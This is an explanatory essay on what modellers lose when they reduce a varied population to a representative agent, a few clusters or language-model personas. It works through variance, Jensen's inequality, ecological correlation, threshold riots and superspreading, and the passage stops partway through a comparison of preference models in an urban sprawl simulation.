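# What is lost when a varied population is reduced to a few representative types

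## What does it mean to replace a population with a few types?

Economists, epidemiologists and planners often study more people than they could describe individually, so they work with a simplified population in which a few imagined people stand for many real ones. This simplification removes some or all of the population's heterogeneity, meaning the differences between individuals in traits, preferences or behaviour. Depending on the question, those differences may be irrelevant or may determine the answer.

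Replacing a population with a few types can mean at least three different operations, which people often confuse. A modeller can average everyone into a representative agent, a single imagined person whose choices stand for those of the whole population. She can cluster people into a small number of types (sometimes called "archetypes"), each a single description that stands for everyone in a group. Or she can give a language model a few attributes of a person, ask it the same question many times, and treat the answers as if they came from many people.

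A small invented town can illustrate all of them. It has 1,000 adults and one bus line. In a normal week, 600 of the adults never take the bus, 300 take it twice, to the market and back, and 100 take it twelve times, to work and back on six days. Together they make 1,800 trips.

### One average resident

Dividing 1,800 weekly trips by 1,000 adults gives a representative agent who rides 1.8 times a week. Nobody in the town does that, but a thousand copies of this agent would make the correct total of 1,800 trips. However, very different towns can have the same average resident. If 900 adults rode twice a week and the other 100 never rode, the average would still be 1.8, but the town would have no commuters.

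In economics, the representative agent is an imagined consumer or firm with its own preferences and budget, whose choices match the combined choices of everybody. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, trace the idea to Alfred Marshall's "representative firm", which he used as an analytical convenience. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains that the idea caught on because economists wanted to base their accounts of whole economies on individual choice and still get a unique and stable equilibrium, a state to which the economy returns after a disturbance. A model with one textbook consumer meets both requirements, but a model with many is not guaranteed to have such an equilibrium. Assuming that the economy behaves like one person was an easy way to avoid this problem, but Kirman thought it was a bad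 one.

### A handful of types

Clustering methods sort people into groups whose members resemble one another. In k-means, a very common method, the modeller chooses the number of types, K, and makes an initial guess at each. The algorithm assigns each person to the nearest type, then moves each type to the average of the people assigned to it. It repeats these two steps until nobody changes type.

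Suppose K = 2 in the bus town, and the starting guesses are 0 and 3 trips a week. The 600 people who never ride join the type at 0. The market-goers, at 2 trips, are closer to 3, so they join the commuters there. The average of that group is 4.5, which is farther from the market-goers than 0 is, so they switch. The new averages are two-thirds of a trip for the 900 people in the large group and 12 trips for the 100 commuters. Nobody switches after that, so the procedure stops.

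The two types again preserve the total, since 900 times two-thirds plus 100 times 12 is 1,800. Commuters now have their own type, but people who use the bus on market day are grouped with people who never use it. A third type would separate those two groups, and a thousand types would preserve every difference without simplifying the population. There is no general rule for choosing K.

Real surveys record many attributes, and k-means measures nearness by adding up squared differences across all of them, so an income in pounds will outweigh an age in years unless the analyst rescales both. The choice of attributes matters even more. If the town's survey had asked only about age and income, the resulting types would separate commuters from everyone else only as far as commuting correlates with age and income.

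### Many answers from one language model

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Teaching slides in Bryn Mawr College's *20 LLMs* (2025) describe generation as two repeated steps: compute a probability for each possible next token given the text so far, then draw one token from that distribution. Drawing a token is called sampling and works like rolling a weighted die, so the same question can get different answers.

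A researcher who wants a language model to answer like a particular sort of person writes a persona, a description of someone, and instructs the model to reply as that person. If the questions come from a survey, the result is usually called a simulated respondent. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (Chopra, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical persona in a simulation of New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. The prompt gives a gender, an age, a region and a monthly income, along with the local case numbers, the months since the pandemic began and the size of a stimulus payment. The model must then say whether this person will isolate at home or go to work. It is told to answer yes or no, and not to answer "There isn't enough information". Only the first four details describe the person, so two New Yorkers who match on all four have the same persona, even if one owns a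 car and the other looks after a sick parent.

Suppose the persona in the bus town is a woman of 44 on a modest income, and the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to her making no trips a week, 29 per cent to two trips and 1 per cent to twelve (these figures are made up). A thousand draws will give roughly 700 people who never ride, 290 market-goers and 10 commuters, who together make about 700 trips a week, compared with the true figure of 1,800.

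This error could not have happened with the average or the clusters, because both are calculated from the town's own records in a way that guarantees the correct total. A language model has only the persona and its training, and nothing ties its probabilities to this town. A researcher can do better by writing a thousand personas that match the census, which at least gets the mix of ages and incomes right. The researcher would still need to check whether the model's answers for each persona match those of real people with the same attributes.

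A subtler difference is that the ten commuters in the sample are commuters only by chance. Asking the same persona again may turn a commuter into someone who never rides, whereas the hundred real commuters will still be riding the bus next week. Their habit is a stable difference, one that persists when somebody asks or observes them again. A set of answers can match the population's distribution exactly and still contain no stable differences.

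Researchers can widen or narrow the spread with a setting called temperature. The model first computes a score z for every possible token w. Slides from the University of Washington give the rule for turning scores into probabilities at temperature T:

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens w′. A low T exaggerates the gaps between scores and a high T shrinks them. If the made-up figures above hold at T = 1, then at T = 0.5 the twelve-trip answer turns up less than once in 5,000 draws, and at T = 2 it turns up in about 7 per cent of them. The commuters multiply, but the model has learned nothing new about who commutes; every unlikely answer gains in the same way, including the silly ones. The programming site Real Python notes that higher settings cost coherence, and that even a temperature of zero does not make the output fully repeatable. It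 also reports that some vendors have withdrawn the setting, and that Anthropic's interface rejects any value but 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers have usually reshaped the model's probabilities long before a researcher writes a persona. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rank two or more answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses those rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to give high scores to the kind of answer people preferred. The developer then trains the language model towards answers that score well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says the purpose is to make a model behave in line with human preferences, for example by following instructions better or acting more like a chatbot. That aim is sensible for an assistant, but it doesn't require the model's answers to vary as much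 as those of a town's residents would.

### Letting the people interact

In an agent-based model, the imagined residents would act as well as be counted. Such a model is a simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact, while the modeller observes the overall result. Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, list its parts as the agents, an environment and the interactions among them, which can be direct or pass through the environment. The rules can be simple. In one example from Axtell and Farmer, a seller lowers prices by 5 per cent when stock exceeds a target. The modeller does not specify the overall result in advance, and a run shows only that these starting conditions and rules lead to this outcome. Where chance plays a part, modellers repeat the run many times.

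In a small example, a bus service has two types of rider, 300 market-goers and 100 commuters. Each market-goer stops riding if the fare goes above £2.50, and each commuter stops if it goes above £5. The operator needs £4,000 a week and adds £1 to the fare whenever takings fall short. At £2, the riders' 1,800 weekly trips bring in £3,600, so the operator raises the fare to £3. The market-goers stop riding, and the commuters' 1,200 trips again bring in £3,600, so the fare goes up to £4. Takings then reach £4,800 and the fare stops rising, with 100 of the 400 riders left.

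Another run with a thousand copies of the average resident predicts that everyone will keep riding at £3, because the average limit among people who ride is a little over £3. It also predicts that takings will rise to £5,400. This forecast is wrong about the fare, the takings and the ridership.

The two-type version gives exactly the same fares and takings as the full town if the large group has a limit of £2.50, which is the limit of everyone in it who rides. It doesn't matter for fares and takings whether 300 or 900 people make those 600 trips, because the trips all disappear at the same fare. But the two-type model gives the wrong number of people who lost their bus, 900 instead of 300.

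### Why modellers simplify anyway

The obvious reason to use a few types is to save computation. Chopra and colleagues report that existing software can simulate tens of millions of agents on consumer-grade graphics chips if the agents follow simple rules. But querying a language model for every agent at every step is infeasible for a city of 8.4 million, and the earlier simulations they list had 25, 100, 300 or 1,000 agents. They query the model about types instead. Simulating each person in more detail may also add little to the results. *SenseWalk* (2026), a paper on simulating people's movements with language models, warns that rich individual reasoning can average out in large totals, and points to macroeconomic models that capture demand with simple consumption rules.

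Data are also limited, and a modeller who lacks facts about individuals has to invent the differences between them or leave those differences out. Axtell and Farmer describe a model of the Washington, D.C. housing bubble built on county property records, mortgage data and sales listings. In principle, it can run with one agent for every real household. It tracked prices, unsold stock and time on the market reasonably well, but missed the home ownership rate, almost certainly because the modellers had so little data on renting.

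Simple models are also easier to understand. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which showed how a few rules about neighbours can divide a community without copying any real one. Wu, Peng and colleagues argue that trying to copy reality exactly adds parameters and assumptions and makes a model harder to verify. Using types can also help protect privacy. The paper mentions anonymity among the obstacles to building agents from large collections of personal data, and a type that covers several hundred people reveals less about each of them.

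### What the model is for

Whether a loss matters depends on the use. The average resident is good enough for predicting a total, such as next week's trips at an unchanged fare. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether a question could still be answered if every agent were replaced with the population mean. This one could, but the mean has to be correct, and the language model's 700 trips did not meet that requirement.

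Predicting how a system develops is more demanding, as the fare rises showed. Wu and colleagues list tipping points, outcomes that depend on who acts first, and the influence of small minorities among the questions that fail their test. A few types can still be enough if they preserve the differences that drive the process. Axtell and Farmer describe a financial model with only two representative agents, an investment bank that borrows to buy and a value investor that does not. That one difference drives a cycle of booms and crashes roughly ten years long.

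In a forecast, two errors in opposite directions cancel, but a council that wants to know what its residents prefer has made two mistakes if it gets two people's wishes wrong, even when the totals balance. Kirman reports that a representative consumer can match everyone's combined choices and still prefer the situation that every one of them likes less. A group's preferences also need not look like any one person's. Suppose a third of the town ranks the bus first, then road repairs, then a library. Another third ranks road repairs first, then the library, then the bus, and the rest rank the library first, then the bus, then road repairs. Two-thirds prefer the bus to road repairs, two-thirds prefer road repairs to the library, and two-thirds prefer the library to the bus. Wu and colleagues use this puzzle, the Condorcet paradox, to show what averaging preferences cannot capture. A council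 that consulted one average resident would get a clear ranking of the three projects, but two-thirds of the town would prefer another project to the one ranked first.

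## What disappears from the numbers?

All of these simplifications can leave the average unchanged, so a modeller who checks only the average may not notice that anything is missing. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 papers on simulations with language models. Fourteen compared simulations with evidence about real people, and all of them checked the average. Only nine checked how much the agents differed from one another, and seven of those found less variation than among real people.

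### Variation within groups

Variance is the usual measure of spread. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's value and the overall average. In the bus town the average is 1.8 trips a week and the variance is 12.36.

Once a modeller sorts people into groups, each person's distance from the town's average has two parts: the distance from the person to the group's average, and the distance from the group's average to the town's. Inside any group, the distances from people to their own average add up to zero. The cross terms therefore cancel when the modeller squares everything and adds it up, which leaves the law of total variance:

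Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | G)] + Var(E[Y | G])

Y is the trait, G is the group a person belongs to, and E means an average over the population. The first term of the sum is the variation within groups, and the second is the variation between them. Replacing each person's value with their group's average reduces the first term to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

The two types that k-means found in the bus town, at two-thirds of a trip and 12 trips, have a between-group variance of 11.56, which is nearly 94 per cent of the total. The 0.8 that is lost contains the entire difference between people who take the bus to market and people who never board it. Variance squares each person's distance from the mean, so the commuters, who are far from it, have a great deal of weight, and a type of their own is enough to preserve most of the variance.

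Many traits have no natural gaps between groups. Suppose a trait follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and a modeller splits people at zero and represents each half by its average. The two types are then at −0.80 and 0.80, and they preserve about 64 per cent of the variance (0.80 squared). No other pair would preserve more. *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions* (Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes, 2018) calculates the best positions for different numbers of types, meaning those with the smallest average squared distance between a person and the nearest type. Even with the best pair, the model contains nobody above 0.80, although 2.3 per cent of the real population is above 2.

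Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used measurements of 4,063 United States Air Force flyers, whose average height was 175.5 cm with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 6.2 cm. Daniels pointed out that a doorway built for the average man would make about half of them stoop. If a designer used two representative men instead, their heights would be 170.6 cm and 180.4 cm. If heights follow a bell curve, about 21 per cent of the flyers would still have to stoop through a doorway that just fits the taller man.

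These types had an advantage because the modeller grouped people by the trait under study. Personas usually group people by attributes such as age and gender, which may predict that trait poorly. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) examines ten datasets in which people labelled texts on subjective questions. The labellers' recorded attributes explained between 1.4 and 10.6 per cent of the variance in their labels. Some of the remaining variance comes from differences between the texts, which explain up to 70 per cent of the total. The share explained by personal attributes also depends heavily on the question. In data from the American National Election Studies, it was more than 70 per cent.

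A language model playing a persona may not use all the information it has. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measures this by subtracting each question's average answer, so that only the differences between people remain. A model given only people's demographics recovered 2.21 per cent of the human variance, and much fuller personas raised that to 4.44 per cent.

### Averages of curved responses

Losing variance can also give the wrong average for something that depends on the trait. Suppose the bus company charges £2 a trip but caps each person's weekly bill at £10. The 300 market-goers pay £4 each and the 100 commuters pay £10 each, so the company takes £2,200. The average resident makes 1.8 trips and pays £3.60, so a thousand copies of this resident pay £3,600. The model has the right number of trips but overestimates the takings by 64 per cent, because the average resident never reaches the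 cap, while in the real town seven of each commuter's twelve trips bring in nothing extra.

This is an example of Jensen's inequality. When a response curves, the average of people's responses generally differs from the response of the average person. The true average is lower than the average person's response if the curve bends downwards, as it does for the capped bill, and higher if it bends upwards.

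In *Performance in a variable world*, Denny (2019) describes an imaginary animal whose body temperature is 21°C at night and 31°C during the day. If it stayed at the average of 26°C, its metabolic rate would be 4.8 watts per kilogram. Its actual average rate is lower because the curve relating its metabolism to temperature bends downwards there. The same calculation works for a population. In a bed of mussels at low tide, large mussels catch more sun and shade their neighbours, so body temperatures vary and the bed's average performance differs from that of a mussel at the average temperature. Near the coldest temperature an animal can survive, the curve bends upwards, so using the average temperature underestimates the average metabolic rate instead of overestimating it.

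Denny gives a rough formula for the size of the error. If f is the response, m the average of the trait and σ² its variance, then

average response ≈ f(m) + ½ f″(m) σ²

where f″(m) is the second derivative of the response at m, which measures how sharply it bends there. A straight line has no bend and needs no correction. Otherwise, the correction grows with the variance, so types that delete variance also delete part of the correction.

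Suppose the trait follows the standard normal distribution and the response is e to the power of the trait, so that each extra unit multiplies the response by about 2.72. The true average response is 1.65. One average person, at 0, gives a response of 1.00. Two types, at 0.80 and −0.80, give responses of 2.22 and 0.45, which average 1.34. The two types keep 64 per cent of the variance but close only 52 per cent of the gap between 1.00 and 1.65, because much of the response comes from people at the top. The 2.3 per cent of people above 2 produce 16 per cent of the total response, and the higher type is only at 0.80.

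Using types doesn't distort the total if the response follows a straight line within each group. In the bus town with the fare cap, the type representing the large group makes two-thirds of a trip and pays £1.33. Nine hundred copies of it pay £1,200 and the commuters pay £1,000. This total is exactly right because everyone in the large group makes fewer than five trips, and the bill rises in a straight line up to that point. When people also react to one another, a small error in one person's response can cause errors in many other people's responses.

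### Unusual combinations

A type has one value for each trait, so it fixes which traits go together. If the town's bus commuters are 38 on average and everyone else is 52, a model with one type for each group has no 60-year-old bus commuters and no 30-year-olds who don't take the bus. Any two traits that differ between the two types have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line passes through any two points.

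Like variance, the covariance of two traits, which measures how far they rise and fall together, splits into a within-group part and a between-group part. Using group averages deletes the within-group part. People within a group have mixed combinations of traits, which usually blur the overall pattern, so leaving out this variation makes the pattern look much cleaner than it is.

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* uses the 1930 United States census to compare correlations among individual people with correlations among the percentages for whole areas. Among individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. Across the 48 states it was 0.773, and merging the states into the census's nine larger regions raised it to 0.946, even further from the individual figure.

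Grouping can even reverse a relationship. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, with a correlation of 0.118. Across states the correlation was −0.526, and across regions −0.619, because areas with many immigrants tended to have low illiteracy overall. A modeller who made one average resident for each region would conclude that immigrants were unusually literate. Even without averaging, simulated survey respondents can have exaggerated correlations between unrelated opinions, as Bang, Kim and Min (2026) report in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*.

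The number of combinations multiplies with each new attribute, which limits the obvious remedy of making a type for every combination. Two sexes, six age bands, five regions and five income bands make 300 combinations. Adding four levels of education makes 1,200, and adding three political affiliations makes 3,600. In a town of 1,000 adults, at least 2,600 of those combinations would have nobody in them. Ten yes-or-no questions make 1,024 combinations, and twenty make more than a million.

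Daniels's flyers show how quickly the number of average men falls as more measurements are considered. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing. He counted a man as roughly average on one if he fell in a band around the middle, which for most measurements held about a quarter to a third of the men. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of roughly average height. Only 302 of those also had a roughly average chest, and 143 of those had roughly average sleeves. The remaining seven measurements reduced the count to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3, 2 and finally 0.

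Body measurements are related to some extent. If they were unrelated, about six men would have passed the first five tests, judging from the numbers in each band, but 28 did. The relationship was still far too weak for anyone to pass all ten. Even one of the last two men remaining was less average than he seemed, since only 62 of the 100 measurements Daniels checked for him were in the middle 40 per cent of the population. Sorting each of the ten clothing measurements into small, average and large would give a modeller 59,049 combinations, more than fourteen for every man in the survey.

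### Differences that last

A single good survey would reveal the losses described so far, but it would not reveal the loss of information about how each person behaves over time. For example, two towns of 1,000 people might respond differently to an epidemic. In one, the same 500 people stay at home every week and the other 500 never do. In the other, everybody tosses a coin each Monday and stays at home that week if it lands heads. A survey in any week would find about 500 people at home in both towns.

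After ten weeks, 500 people in the divided town have never stayed at home. In the coin-tossing town, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of tossing ten tails in a row, so probably about one person has never stayed at home. If the 500 go out because they can't afford to miss work, sick pay might help them, but the coin-tossing town has no such group.

The law of total variance distinguishes the two towns if we treat each person as a group and each week as an observation. If a week at home scores 1 and a week out scores 0, the total variance is 0.25 in both towns. All of it is between people in the divided town and within people in the coin-tossing town, so the between-person share is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Bang and colleagues use this share to measure how reliably simulated people repeat their answers.

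Economists met this problem in employment records. In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) imagines that each person has an urn of red and black balls, draws one each period, puts it back, and works that period if the ball is red. Every urn might hold the same mixture, or some might be all red and the rest all black, so that some people always work and others never do. Heckman credits Ben Porath with noticing, in 1973, that figures on women's employment at a single point in time are consistent with either case.

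Following the same people over time can rule out identical urns, but the urns may have started out identical. If working makes people more employable, each red ball they draw adds extra red balls to their urn, and they grow apart through experience. Past work would then predict future work, just as it does when people differ permanently. Heckman found that, for married women past their childbearing years, past employment affected later employment even after he allowed for other lasting differences between them. Methods that handled those differences badly greatly exaggerated the effect.

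If being unemployed makes people more likely to be unemployed again, a short-term programme that finds them jobs can lower unemployment for years. If instead some people have a higher risk of unemployment throughout, the benefit ends with the programme.

Simplification can hide lasting differences between people or create false ones. Replacing the divided town's residents with one average resident who stays at home half the time makes it look like the coin-tossing town, and so does drawing repeatedly from one language-model persona. Clustering a single week's records can cause the opposite error. In the coin-tossing town, it would produce one type who stays at home and another who goes out. If a modeller kept those habits fixed for ten weeks, the model would show a permanent division based only on one Monday's coin tosses.

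### Rare people in small samples

Sampling can also miss people before anyone groups them. Suppose 0.1 per cent of a city of 8.4 million, or 8,400 people, have some unusual trait. A random sample of n people misses all of them with probability 0.999 to the power of n, which is 0.74 for a sample of 300.

Chopra and colleagues listed simulations with 25, 100, 300 and 1,000 agents. Even if the modellers drew their agents at random from a real population, the chances of missing this group would be 98, 90, 74 and 37 per cent respectively. A simulation would need about 3,000 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member of the group.

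Samples that do include the group overstate its share. Even one person in 300 is 0.33 per cent of the sample, more than three times the true share. The shares average out correctly across many samples, but no single sample of 300 can contain the group in its true proportion.

This also limits a method Denny recommends for curved responses, which is to draw random values from the population and average the responses to them. He considers more than about 30 draws enough for his temperature curves, which have a maximum. The exponential response has no maximum, and its average depends on rare people, so an estimate from 30 draws would have a standard error of about 0.39. If the true average is 1.65, an estimate of 1.3 or 2.0 would not be unusual.

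### What more types can fix

For a single trait, adding types works well. Chakraborty and colleagues calculate the positions that minimise the lost variance for a standard normal trait. The table uses these positions and the exponential response from above.

| Number of types | Variance lost | Highest type | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 36.3% | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 1.22 | 1.46 |
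| 5 | 8.0% | 1.72 | 1.55 |
| 8 | 3.5% | 2.15 | 1.60 |
| The whole population | 0% | No limit | 1.65 |

Recovering the tail, the rare values at the edge of the distribution, takes more types than recovering the variance. With six or fewer types, none lies above 2. With seven, the highest is at 2.03 and represents everyone above 1.61, who are 5.4 per cent of the population. The model therefore goes from having nobody above 2 to having more than twice as many people there as it should. A modeller who cares about people above 2 would do better to give them their own type, even though this preserves less of the total variance.

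Adding types helps much less with combinations of traits than with a single trait. If ten traits are unrelated and equally variable, the best two types keep only 6.4 per cent of the total variance, because two types can separate people in only one direction. Once there are many types, doubling their number cuts the lost variance by about three-quarters for one trait but by only about 13 per cent for ten. Closely correlated traits are easier to represent because fewer combinations of them occur.

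A modeller who has observed each person only once cannot identify stable differences between people, however many types the model has. Even with a thousand types, one for each resident, the records would fit both the divided town and the coin-tossing town. To tell the two apart, the modeller would need to observe the same people a second time.

Using more types cannot recover a rare group that the sample missed. Splitting 300 people into 50 types leaves an average of six in each, which makes every type's mean less certain, and the sample still includes none of the 8,400 people in the city with the unusual trait.

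## When do rare people change what a whole group does?

Leaving one person in a thousand out of a model usually has little effect on a total if everyone acts independently, but it can have a large effect if people react to one another, because each person's choice changes the situation the next person faces.

### A riot that depends on one person

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person at 0 breaks a window, the person at 1 joins, then the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

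If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that a newspaper would probably report the first riot as the work of a radical crowd and the second as the work of a lone troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

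A hundred copies of the average person would not riot in either case, because each would wait for about 50 others to riot first. A forecast of no rioters is wrong by 100 people for the first crowd but nearly right for the second.

Five types do no better. Suppose a modeller sorts the first crowd by threshold into five blocks of 20 and averages each block, giving types with thresholds of 9.5, 29.5, 49.5, 69.5 and 89.5. These types preserve 96 per cent of the variance, but none has a threshold of 0, so nobody starts a riot. Even fifty types, each covering two people, predict no riot. They preserve 99.97 per cent of the variance, but the person who would have broken the window now has a threshold of 0.5. The modeller could instead represent each block of 20 by its boldest member. The model would then predict that twenty people riot unprompted and everyone else follows, which is correct for the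 first crowd but badly wrong for the second.

Granovetter's general method uses a function F, where F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, put the condition for a full riot in terms of numbers of people: for every number L smaller than the crowd, more than L people must have a threshold of L or lower. A single gap anywhere breaks the chain, but its position determines the damage. If the person at 90 had a threshold of 91 instead, the riot would still reach 90 people.

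Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average threshold of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly all 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

The eight types that best preserve the variance of a bell curve miss this jump, even though they keep 96.5 per cent of the variance in thresholds. In both crowds, the boldest type has a threshold below zero, so it riots without waiting for anyone else. It represents 4 per cent of the people, and the next type joins only once at least 7 per cent are rioting, so the model predicts four rioters each time.

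Sampling causes a similar problem. Suppose 1 per cent of a city's people are at each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. Granovetter calculates that 37 per cent of crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14 per cent will have one person at 0 but nobody at 1. More than half the crowds therefore produce no rioters or only one. Two cities with identical populations could have very different histories of rioting. A modeller who simulated a single random crowd could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either city.

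### How fragile is the example?

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko argue that much of the sensitivity to a single person comes from this assumption. They let people make mistakes, and also let rioters drop out. If T is a person's threshold and L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting, the probability that the person riots is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

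where a smaller m means more mistakes. They mostly use m = 0.2, at which people depart from their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average.

Researchers simulated crowds of 100 people, drawing their thresholds for joining a riot from the bell curve at its critical point, with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone rioted in about a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. When people made occasional mistakes, every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps, because somebody would join too early and the riot could spread past a gap in the thresholds. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable because they have larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might join early by mistake.

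One missing person therefore matters much less in a large crowd of fallible people than in Granovetter's original example, but the average person is still a poor substitute for the crowd. By Macy and Evtushenko's formula, someone with a threshold of 25 has a 0.7 per cent chance of rioting when nobody else is. A hundred copies of that person would produce about one rioter at a time, too few to draw in the rest, whereas everyone in the varied crowd with the same average threshold riots.

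The outcome also depends on who knows whom. Granovetter reports simulations in which people give more weight to their friends' behaviour than to strangers'. In most of the settings tried, the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds most often ended up with one rioter instead of 100. Even a list of types with the right thresholds in the right proportions would leave out these friendships.

### A committed quarter

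Granovetter's article did not test the model on real people. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested a related idea, that a minority can overturn a convention once it reaches a critical size. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. After each group had settled on one, the researchers' confederates pushed for another. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random and varied the share of confederates.

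Minorities smaller than 25 per cent failed to overturn the norm, while those that reached the critical size consistently succeeded. The exact figure is specific to this set-up, in which everyone could interact with everyone else and earned money by agreeing. A quarter of a group is also too large to call rare. But the result shows that a modest change in the size of a minority can abruptly change how real people behave, and random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to the kinds of people in each group.

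The confederates differed from everyone else mainly in refusing to change their position. A survey asking which norm people preferred would record the minority's preference but not how firmly they held it. If a modeller then assumed the minority was as willing to conform as everyone else, the minority would probably adopt the majority's norm in the model. Two types, committed people and everyone else, might be enough here, provided the committed people keep their position from one round to the next.

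The modeller would also need the right number of committed people in each simulated group. If exactly a quarter of a population were committed and the modeller drew groups of 20 at random, 41 per cent of the groups would have fewer than five committed members. Those groups would be below the threshold even though the population as a whole met it.

### Diseases with the same average

Epidemiologists often summarise a disease by its reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, a hundred copies of the average patient infect 200 people, who infect 400 more. Real patients vary greatly in how many people they infect. When one person infects many others, epidemiologists call it *superspreading*.

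In 2005, Lloyd-Smith and colleagues proposed treating each patient's own reproduction number as a draw from a distribution, as *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes* explains. They used the negative binomial distribution for the number of people each patient infects. Its average is R, and a second number, k, describes how much that number varies between patients. A smaller k means fewer patients cause most of the infections.

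This distribution makes it possible to calculate the probability, q, that an outbreak starting with one person dies out by itself. If the first patient infects n people, the outbreak dies out only if all n chains of infection do, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

and the smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer. The table applies this formula to three diseases with R = 2, assuming that there are always plenty of people left to infect. The last column counts new cases in the fifth round of transmission, averaged over the outbreaks that have lasted that long.

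| Differences between patients | Patients who infect nobody | Outbreaks that die out | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (chance alone) | 14% | 20% | 40 |
| Moderate (k = 1) | 33% | 50% | 63 |
| Large (k = 0.1) | 74% | 89% | 274 |

All three diseases average 32 new cases in the fifth round if outbreaks that have died out count as zero. The most unequal disease usually dies out, but when it survives, it produces nearly seven times as many cases in that round as the disease with equal patients. A health department that planned for 32 cases would almost always have planned for too many or too few.

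Infected people can differ greatly in how many others they infect. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a review of 26 studies of the virus that causes COVID-19, 21 of which found significantly unequal transmission. Estimates of k ranged from 0.01 to 0.72, and estimates of the share of people who caused 80 per cent of infections ranged from 1 to 38 per cent. These ranges are too wide for a modeller to rely on a single published value.

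Two well-chosen types can capture most of the effect. Suppose one patient in ten infects an average of 20 people and the other nine infect nobody. R is still 2, and 92 per cent of outbreaks die out, compared with 89 per cent in the last row of the table. But it is hard to know who belongs to which type. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz observe that the superspreaders in the 2003 SARS epidemic shared no obvious attributes that would have identified them in advance. If age and sex don't predict who will be a superspreader, types based on age and sex will have similar average infectiousness, and all the important variation will be within them. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues add that individual variation had historically received much less attention than differences between groups.

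The cause of superspreading also matters. In the calculations above, patients differ in how many people they infect, but not in how likely they are to become infected. People with many contacts are more likely both to become infected and to infect others.

Suppose 900 residents of a town have five contacts each while they are infectious, and 100 residents have 55. The average is ten, so if the disease passes on in 5 per cent of contacts, a resident with the average number of contacts infects 0.5 others, and the outbreak should die out. But the 100 busy residents account for more than half of all contacts, so the infection reaches them disproportionately often. If people mix at random, the person at the other end of a contact has 32.5 contacts on average, and the average newly infected person will infect about 1.6 others. The outbreak can then grow, at least until many of the busy residents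 have had the disease. Variation in contacts can therefore allow an epidemic that a model of the average resident would rule out, whereas variation in infectiousness alone makes outbreaks more likely to die out.

### Seven groups of house-hunters

In the riot and the epidemic, a modeller who knew who the important people were could give them their own type. Deciding how to represent a population is harder when everybody differs a little. *Effects of heterogeneity in residential preferences on an agent-based model* (Brown and Robinson, 2006) compares several ways of doing so in one model of urban sprawl.

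Their households choose where to live according to how much they value beautiful surroundings, neighbours similar to themselves, and nearness to services such as jobs. The preferences came from a survey of southeastern Michigan, where an earlier analysis had found seven groups of residents. *Characterizing location preferences in an exurban population* (Fernandez and colleagues, 2005) identifies the survey as the 2001 Detroit Area Study.

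A teaching guide to the model, the University of Waterloo's *SOME-REP*, gives more detail. Each arriving household looks at 15 random locations out of 5,625 and takes the best. The modeller measures sprawl by counting the homes more than 31 cells from the original service centre. Brown and Robinson filled this model in five ways:

| Case | Preferences given to households | Differences between groups | Differences within groups |
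|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Drawn at random, without using the survey | No groups | No groups |
| Homogeneous | The survey average for everyone | Removed | Removed |
| Normal | Drawn from one bell curve fitted to the whole survey | Blended into one spread | Blended into one spread |
| Group mean | The average of the household's group | Kept | Removed |
| Group normal | Drawn from a bell curve fitted to the household's group | Kept | Kept approximately |

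Comparing the last two cases isolates what is lost by using types. Both have the same seven groups in the same proportions, and the only change is whether members of a group can differ from one another.

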